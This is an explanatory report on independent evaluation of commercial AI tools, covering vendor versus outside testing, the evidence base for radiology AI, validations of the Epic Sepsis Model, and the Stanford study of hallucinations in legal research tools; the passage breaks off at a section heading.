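# Independent evaluation of commercial AI tools in professional work

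## What independent evaluation is and why vendor testing leaves a gap

In an independent evaluation of a commercial AI tool, people whom the vendor neither employs nor controls design the test, analyse the results and publish them. The vendor is the company that makes or sells the tool. Commercial AI tools now draft police reports, write up doctors' appointments, answer legal questions, suggest code and mark suspicious regions on scans. Some use narrow models that turn a patient's data into a risk score. Many of the newer ones use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text, like the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Vendors publish figures on how well their products work, and buyers often have little other evidence.

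*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluators as independent if they are free to use their own judgement on method and interpretation, and to report what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. The paper adds that they need the means to run and repeat the tests and enough continuity to keep testing. Many evaluations meet these conditions only in part, so independence comes in degrees. A later section discusses this and the legal barriers.

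### Testing the model, the product and the work

A hypothetical housing-advice office with forty caseworkers wants to buy a tool that drafts letters to landlords and flags files with a court deadline in the next two weeks. The vendor promises in its brochure that the drafts will be 96% accurate and that the tool will halve writing time.

The 96% could come from a test of the model, in which engineers give the LLM a preset list of prompts before release and score its answers. A standard list of this kind is called a benchmark. But the office is buying a deployed tool, meaning a product that professionals use in their work, with its interface, search functions and settings as well as the model inside. Many such tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the tool first looks up documents and the LLM then answers from them. Even an excellent LLM will produce a bad letter if the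 search returns last year's rent rules. Testing the product can catch that, but it doesn't show how caseworkers use the drafts. Someone has to study the work itself to learn whether a caseworker with nine letters to send late on a Friday skims the draft, or distrusts it and starts again from a blank page.

Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, sort evaluation methods by the questions they can answer. Benchmarks can measure, for example, how often a system gives the most accurate answer. Verification and validation address whether a system performs as its vendor claims, while finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires a program evaluation. In their view, the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they leave out how people interpret the output and act on it.

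The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried testing the same applications at several levels. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to stress the application, and field testing to see how people engage with it in regular use. NIST (2025) later published example scores on a ten-point scale where higher means more risk. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 under preset prompts and 2.80 in field testing. An application for information about TV series scored 2.29 under preset prompts and 4.29 in field testing. The size of each gap means little, because the field scores include users' questionnaire answers, which preset prompts can't produce. Still, nobody could have predicted the field scores from the preset-prompt scores.

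Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared LLMs' performance on their own with that of people using them. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full scenarios directly, the three LLMs in the study named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. The transcripts show that users left out symptoms, so a relevant condition came up in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations. Even when one came up, users often left it out of their final answers. Tests with simulated patients did not predict people's results either.

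The participants were lay people, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how a doctor would do with a current tool. But Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists and physicians working with AI also did worse than the AI alone, so expertise by itself does not seem to prevent the drop.

### What vendors know and what they choose

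There are good reasons to take vendor testing seriously. A vendor can test a product before anyone else has it and fix what fails. It knows the model version and settings in use. It may have run a drafting tool on fifty thousand letters from other offices, a larger sample than any outsider is likely to have.

Some facts are available only to the vendor. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and more rigorously than developers did. But only developers could report with authority on where the data came from, what the system cost and what it ran on. In interviews, developers gave such disclosures low priority unless a sale or a legal duty depended on them. The study covers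 general-purpose models, but vendors of legal or medical software presumably have the same kind of knowledge.

A figure can mislead without anyone lying, because it depends on choices about the test. For the brochure's figure, someone chose the test letters, the comparator (what the tool is measured against) and the outcome. The letters may have been routine ones. Typing from scratch is a slower comparator than using the templates the office already has. Minutes to a first draft will fall much further than minutes until a checked letter goes out. Each choice is defensible, but together they could account for most of the promised saving.

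Vendors also choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous answers. They found that a few companies could test many model variants in private and keep only the best score; Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with those companies.) Picking the best of many scores inflates the figure even when the variants are equally good, because part of every score is luck. The same happens when a vendor pilots a tool in ten offices and reports only the best result. If the ten results scatter around the true figure with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best will be nearly eight points too high on average.

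Medicine has had this problem for longer. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. A 2012 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as other studies to report a positive outcome, according to the summary in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. The review found no difference in risk of bias, so careless methods probably don't explain the gap. Some of it may be innocent, since companies have reason to fund trials of products they expect to work.

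Universities, like vendors, often leave results unpublished. Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, followed 316 registered health-AI studies that finished before 2021. Three years after completion, 251 of them (79.4%) had disclosed no results in the registry or in a journal. In the larger set of all completed studies, industry sponsors had published 13.7% of their studies in journals within three years, and universities 15.1%. Trials without a statistically significant result are the most likely to go unpublished or be published late, mainly because investigators or sponsors never submit them, according to the guideline *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. An outside evaluator doesn't have the vendor's stake in the result but still has its own reasons not to publish a dull one.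 One remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the questions, measures and analysis before seeing the data.

### Four designs for one office

Suppose the office asks a university group to check the tool. The group could use any of the four designs from the cases in later sections.

The cheapest design is external validation on records, which checks a model's accuracy on data from a place or time that its developer did not use. The researchers take last year's closed files, run the deadline flag over them as they stood on arrival, and compare the flags with the real deadlines. If 200 files had a real deadline and the tool flagged 150 of them, its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 75%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 69% to 80%. If the tool flagged 15 of 20 such files, the sensitivity would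 be the same, but the interval would run from about 53% to 89%. The researchers must also count false alarms, since a tool that flags every file has perfect sensitivity and is useless. This design measures whether the flags are right at this office, but not whether a caseworker would have acted on one or already had the date in the diary.

For the letters, the researchers can write a fixed set of a hundred requests, submit each one to the tool as sold and to a general chatbot, and have experienced caseworkers score the results without knowing which system wrote what, a method called blinded grading. This shows how often the tool is right on those requests and whether it beats the chatbot. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that an LLM presents as fact, but studies may count hallucinations differently. If one study counts only invented statutes and another also counts real statutes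 that do not support the point, their rates are not comparable. The test also does not show whether the hundred requests resemble the office's post, or whether caseworkers would catch the errors.

To see what happens at work, the office could give the tool to twenty volunteers and make a before-and-after comparison with non-users. Say the volunteers' average time per letter falls from 40 minutes to 30. Over the same months the other twenty caseworkers go from 40 to 36, perhaps because the rules got simpler. The estimated effect is then six minutes:

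(40 − 30) − (40 − 36) = 6

The subtraction removes effects common to both groups. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and volunteers may be the people who were already getting faster.

A randomized trial removes that doubt by randomly assigning the tool to people or to individual letters, so that the only systematic difference between the groups is whether they get the tool. Randomly assigning whole groups, such as all of one caseworker's letters, is called cluster randomization, and it affects how large the trial has to be. The researchers name one primary outcome in advance as the main test, which here might be the number of minutes until a checked letter goes out. They may add a process outcome, which measures how the work was done, such as the quality of the letters. A tool can improve the quality of the letters without affecting whether tenants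 keep their homes.

Of the four, the trial best shows whether the tool caused a difference, but its result applies to the version, people and level of practice tested. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run such studies, nearly all of them randomized. One complained that people conflate how well users do with AI now and how well they will do after years of practice. Publication is not certain for these studies either. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 they discussed, for proprietary or security reasons.

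### How much independent evidence exists

For most professions, nobody has counted how many commercial AI tools have been independently evaluated. Radiology is the exception, because its software needs a CE mark, the European certification for medical devices, before it can be sold in Europe, and a Dutch group keeps a public list of the certified products.

van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, took 100 products that had the mark by April 2020, searched for peer-reviewed papers on each and asked the vendors for more. For 64 products they found none. The other 36 had 237 papers between them, and 116 of those (49%) had neither vendor funding nor a vendor's employee among the authors. Most of the work was retrospective, and most of it measured accuracy. Only 18 products had any paper on what came after: whether radiologists diagnosed better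 with the software, whether treatment changed, how patients fared or what it cost.

The follow-up, *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), covers papers up to March 2023. By then the list had grown to 173 products, and 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper, up from 36%. The share with evidence beyond accuracy rose from 18% to 31%. Products seem to gain evidence as they age. Among the 85 products on both lists, the share with at least one paper rose from 39% to 81%. Still, 39% of all products had only one to three papers.

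Of the 421 papers new to the second survey, 188 (45%) were independent of vendors, about four points lower than the share in the first survey. The drop could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a fall of twelve points to a rise of four. The 45% applies only to the new papers, not to all 639 in the update. Across both batches, 304 of 658 papers (46%) were independent, before 19 papers on discontinued products were removed. These percentages count papers rather than products. A few much-studied products can account for most of the independent papers, so a hospital choosing a particular product may find none about it.

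Vendors may well hold more evidence than this. As Antonissen and colleagues note, European law requires clinical evidence before certification and monitoring afterwards, but the files are not public. US records are more open but not much fuller. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 903 AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration. Of these, 505 reported a clinical performance study, 218 stated that none had been done, and the rest did not specify. Twelve of the 505 studies were randomised.

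In *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026) counted 16 certified products for finding and measuring lung nodules, six of which had no peer-reviewed paper. Of the 60 papers on the other ten, 27 (45%) were independent of the vendor, four tested the AI prospectively, and none reported patient outcomes. The independent share was 38% for eye imaging in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* and 86% for stroke software in *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, though the most favourable claims for newer uses of stroke software often came from manufacturers.

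It is unclear whether vendor funding changes measured accuracy. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pools studies of software that looks for broken bones. Sensitivity was 0.94 in four industry-funded studies and 0.89 in eleven others. Specificity, the share of healthy cases that the software correctly leaves unflagged, was 0.86 with industry funding and 0.90 without. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures. Software set to flag more readily would also have higher sensitivity and lower specificity, so the comparison does not show that funded studies overstate the product's accuracy. It also covers only published studies.

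## Checking the Epic Sepsis Model against hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, put the number of adult hospitalizations with sepsis in the United States at about 1.7 million a year, and cite evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour's delay in treatment. Every hospital has the main treatments, antibiotics and fluids, but sepsis is hard to recognize in time because early signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes.

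Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, offers a model meant to help them notice sepsis sooner. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model multiplies items in a patient's electronic record, including antibiotic treatment, by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is supposed to be the percent chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen. Epic built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

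Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold, but the area has a simpler meaning. Pick one patient with sepsis and one without, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(sepsis score > other score) + ½ × P(tie)

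Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The AUC does not depend on where a hospital sets its threshold or on how common sepsis is, but it does depend on which patients are being compared. Ranking a patient with sepsis above someone with a sprained wrist is much easier than ranking the same patient above someone with advanced cancer and a fever.

### The 2021 study at Michigan

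Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at Michigan's health system, which already had a licence for the model. This allowed him and his colleagues to test it on their own hospital's records. They published the result in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021.

The team analyzed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, along with the scores that the software had calculated every 15 minutes during each stay. A hospitalization counted as sepsis if it met either of two definitions. One was the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is based on blood cultures, antibiotics and organ dysfunction. The other required a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours of one another. At least one definition was met in 2,552 hospitalizations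 (7%).

The team then excluded every score recorded after the patient met the sepsis definition, because a warning at that point is too late to be a prediction. It also excluded hospitalizations in which the model's alerts could have reached staff and changed the care. Accounts of the first exclusion differ. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the cut-off at the moment a clinician intervened. But *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the model at the same hospital, puts it at the moment the patient met the sepsis definition, and the later study's own results fit that account.

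The model's AUC was 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). Matching each of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis to each of the 35,903 without gives about 92 million pairs. The model ranked about 58 million of these pairs correctly and 34 million incorrectly, counting each tie as half correct and half incorrect.

The AUC says little about a shift on the ward, where staff see alerts. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. The rest is arithmetic:

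2,552 − 1,709 = 843 cases found

843 ÷ 2,552 = 33% sensitivity

843 ÷ 6,971 = 12% of alerts correct

6,971 ÷ 843 = about 8 alerts per true case

These figures count one alert per hospitalization. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15 patients evaluated per case of sepsis for the same strategy, but the counts work out to eight, which is also Singh's figure. Staff who rechecked a patient every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would have needed 109 evaluations to find one case.

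Patients with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, roughly double the average of 6.6%, so the alerts had some value. But 5.4% of patients without an alert also had sepsis, so a nurse could take almost no reassurance from the absence of one.

Doctors also already knew about many of the 843 cases the model flagged. In 660 of them, the patient received antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. An alert might have sped up treatment for the other 183. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% got antibiotics on time anyway. In total, around 870 patients had late antibiotics or none, and the model flagged about a fifth of them, or one for every 38 alerts.

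### Epic's reply and the dispute over labels

Epic argued that the 183 patients counted in its favour, because the model is meant to catch people whom staff might otherwise miss and would likely have caught these patients in live use. In its statement, quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also objected to the study's set-up. It said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before they switch the model on.

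The objection to the threshold of 6 is weak, because Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8 and a hospital committee had chosen 6 for use in practice. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC. A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but it would delay the warning and miss even more cases than the two thirds missed at 6. EHRIntelligence reported on another evaluation in which clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached thresholds of 8 to 10.

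Epic also pointed to a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where mortality among sepsis patients was 4% lower after the hospital turned the alerts on. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could explain the drop. According to Kamran and colleagues, a different study by Burgin and colleagues found that the model did not lead to patients getting antibiotics sooner.

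The better defence of Epic's figure is that it rests on a different definition of sepsis. When developing the model, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. Singh objected that "people bill differently across services and hospitals", and that the model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Cases that clinicians overlooked were not labelled as sepsis. He argued that Epic's definition is of little use to a hospital or its patients, but did not accuse the company of faulty analysis.

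The Prisma study suggests that results depend heavily on how sepsis is defined. It identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. At an alert threshold of 5, the model correctly left 81% of patients without sepsis unflagged, close to the 83% calculated from Michigan's counts, but its sensitivity was 86%, compared with 33% at Michigan. The hospitals also differ, so the definition may not explain all of the gap in sensitivity.

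Customers could hardly have worked this out from Epic's information sheet. Epic said customers have "complete transparency" into the model, but Singh told Contagion, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, that the sheet was confidential and that the developer alone decided what to test and report in it.

### Predictions from before doctors acted

Even the 2021 study may have overstated the model's accuracy. Doctors often start treating sepsis before a patient formally meets the definition, and a model that uses their orders as inputs can raise the patient's risk score because the doctors already suspect sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into the inputs.

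Kamran and colleagues analyzed 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time with an earlier cutoff for the data they included.

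| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis definition was met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUC in the middle row is close to the 2021 figure. The AUC in the last row is no better than chance, and that row matters most to a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis. Blood cultures made the most difference of any single order. The AUC was 0.53 using only scores from before the culture order, compared with 0.61 using only scores from before the order for fluids. Doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so the model seems to have been detecting their suspicion.

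Leakage probably isn't the whole explanation, because any model has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this by training a simple model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that thin early data could account for more than half of Epic's drop. The simple model also did almost as well as Epic's before the sepsis definition was met, and slightly better before treatment.

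The length of a patient's record also affects the AUC. The study represented each hospitalization by its highest score, and the more scores a patient has, the higher the highest is likely to be. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, against 86 for the others, so counting every score up to discharge makes the model look better. Counting only the scores before patients met the sepsis definition has the opposite effect, because half of the patients with sepsis met it within five hours, while many of the others went on collecting scores for days. That may be why the last AUC falls below 0.5, and it may have lowered the 2021 figure somewhat. The model's poor alert counts remain valid, because patients on long stays do set off false alarms.

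### Why the same model did better elsewhere

Both Michigan studies come from one large academic hospital with many complicated patients. Researchers from Michigan and two other universities therefore compared nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with milder cases. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors. Performance can also change over time at the same hospital. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, alerts rose sharply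 across 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give the best measure of how much the model's performance varies between sites, because they applied one definition of sepsis and one method at four health systems. The AUC of the first version ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. So 0.63 was a fair result for Michigan in 2019, and Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 may well have been accurate for the health systems where Epic measured it, but another hospital could not have predicted its own result from either figure.

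### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of weights, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Its label is now Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, instead of a billing code. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, shown by a culture and antibiotics, and a marked worsening of organ function. Epic's own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, but Wong and colleagues had to cite a video call with two Epic employees for these results.

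This time the outside test's results agreed with the vendor's. Wong, who also led the 2021 study, and colleagues examined 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025 at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had trained the model locally. The AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at OHSU, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth, and the new version beat the old one at every site. The new version also largely passed the test that the first had failed, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

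The model still raised many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, which required a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of alerted patients had sepsis. Michigan had about eight alerted patients for each one with sepsis, the same as in 2021, but the model now caught nearly twice the share of cases. This comparison is rough because the two studies define sepsis differently. Staff who responded to every high score and looked for sepsis within 12 hours would have had 21 to 35 alerts per case.

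The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients with sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those cases as misses, as the patients would, lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The high AUCs are also partly due to easy pairs. The 2021 study covered admitted patients, while the newer studies include everyone who came through the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024, and 68% of those patients went home from the emergency department. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Including patients who went home may partly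 explain why Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical visit lasted about five hours, had better figures than Michigan and OHSU.

In Dutta and colleagues' study, the scores ran silently, so no alert could prompt clinicians to place the orders that define a case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues could not rule out this effect in their study, though the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live. Dutta and colleagues also applied three definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's. The difference of 0.09 between the highest and lowest results is greater than the width of Epic's original range.

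Their results on timing are mixed. Excluding predictions made after the order for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC for Sepsis-3, but excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. A measure of the alerts' precision improved with the lactate cutoff. At a threshold chosen to balance misses against false alarms, the model detected 82% of cases, with 8.7 alerts per detected case and a median warning of 3.4 hours.

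Whether 3.4 hours is early depends on how sepsis onset is defined. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would have begun antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. They were no doubt quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey about it than they would be on a busy ward, but a warning can come before the official onset and still be later than a doctor would want. Sepsis-3 also excludes any patient who never gets cultures and antibiotics, as Wong and colleagues point out. Their study therefore can't show whether the model finds the patients whom doctors miss entirely.

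The new version's measured accuracy also depends on how its scores are evaluated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many validations count each patient only once, although the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues instead judged every score on whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 when each patient was counted once.

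Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues set out to test whether the second version saves lives. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The older studies still describe the product that this latter group uses, though the model's AUC at those organisations could be anywhere from Michigan's level to well above it.

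## Testing legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Companies that sell AI to lawyers have made strong claims about avoiding hallucinations. Casetext wrote in 2023 that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw and bought Casetext that year, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. LexisNexis, its main rival, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected these statements and found that none of the companies had published clear evidence for them.

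Lawyers had good reason to want a research tool that didn't hallucinate. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and an earlier study had found that general-purpose LLMs hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Vendors tried to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, using their databases of real cases and statutes.

### What "hallucination-free" could mean

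The vendors did not agree on what they were promising. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response. LexisNexis promised only that its linked citations would lead to real documents. As Magesh and colleagues point out, LexisNexis could keep that promise with a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. They asked its tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and it gave them a real case decided by a different judge.

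They therefore graded both the answer and its citations. An answer is incorrect if it contains any false information. A correct answer is misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support the point. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "No" is incorrect. "Yes", with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. Both count as hallucinations. "Yes" without a citation makes no false claim, so it counts as incomplete. A refusal is also incomplete. An accurate answer is "yes" with a valid source, such as *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right.

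This definition is strict, but it suits legal work because a lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read the case to catch a misgrounded citation. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a public defender who said the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools often cited real cases that did not support the points they were cited for.

### The test of 202 queries

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 queries. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise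 fall on solar panels.

The team preregistered the queries on 22 March 2024, before running them (with one exception), so it could not select the ones that the tools failed. It then pasted each query by hand into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, it also ran them on GPT-4 without a search function, instructing it to cite case law and avoid hedging.

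Three people divided the grading between them. A fourth, working only from the written criteria, regraded a random sample of 48 answers without seeing the first grades, and agreed on 41 of them (85.4%). Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

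The kappa was 0.77, which is good for legal judgements, though two careful readers still disagreed on about one answer in seven. By chance alone, they would have agreed on about 37% of answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 |

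One Lexis+ AI answer contained the kind of error the graders were looking for. According to the answer, if a driver can't produce identification, police may search the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It described the California case *Arturo D.* as upholding such a search and cited *People v. Lopez*. Both cases are real, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.*, so a lawyer who checked only that the citation existed would have put a rule that no longer applied into a brief.

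The products hallucinated for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Bad reasoning by the LLM contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the documents it used seemed relevant. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. If errors were spread evenly over the words, cutting Westlaw's answers to the length of Lexis+ AI's would lower Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to about 22%. Length might therefore explain more than half of the gap between the two products.

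All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But the two from Thomson Reuters left more queries unanswered, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

### How precise the rates are

The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* queries is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The square root gives the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true rate, and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 times that distance. For Lexis+ AI:

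0.17 ± 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 202) = 0.17 ± 0.05

The interval for a 17% rate runs from about 12% to 22%, and the interval for Westlaw's 33% runs from roughly 27% to 40%. These intervals do not overlap, so chance in the selection of queries is unlikely to explain Westlaw's worse result. For the 22 false-premise queries alone, a 17% rate would have a margin of about 16 points either way.

The formula leaves out grading errors. It also treats the queries as a random sample of a larger set, such as all the questions lawyers ask, but the researchers picked them by hand. Thomson Reuters later based its main objection on that choice.

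### The dispute over the product tested

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access. They instead tested the company's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of guides and checklists written by its lawyers rather than cases and statutes. The version Stanford released in May 2024 reported that this product answered 18% of the queries accurately.

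Critics objected that the comparison was unfair because the study had tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI instead of its Westlaw tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) noted that the researchers had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim of reducing hallucinations "to nearly zero" without acknowledging that he meant the Westlaw tool. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, pointed to one of the paper's examples, a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise, but Westlaw's tool corrected it. That example came from a trial run and did not count towards the published rates, but Lambert was right that the study had tested the wrong product for legal research.

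Emily Colbert, who manages Practical Law, made the same complaint in Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*. She added that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its library, so many of the "incomplete" answers were intended. The objection is weaker because the company had refused access to the right tool. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor on the team, told LawSites that the refusals of access illustrated the study's point about the lack of transparency.

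Thomson Reuters and the researchers disagree about when the company gave them access to Westlaw's tool. Colbert wrote that it did so in the days before publication, after the researchers had offered an advance look at the paper. Magesh and colleagues say they got access after the first release. They ran the queries on the tool between 23 and 27 May and published the revised results on 30 May. Thomson Reuters considered this the right product to test and had expected it to do well. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

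Two days later LexisNexis published *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), whose headline claimed "more than three times" the rate of accurate responses of the Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI's rate was about one and a half times that of Westlaw's tool.

### Whether hard questions inflated the rates

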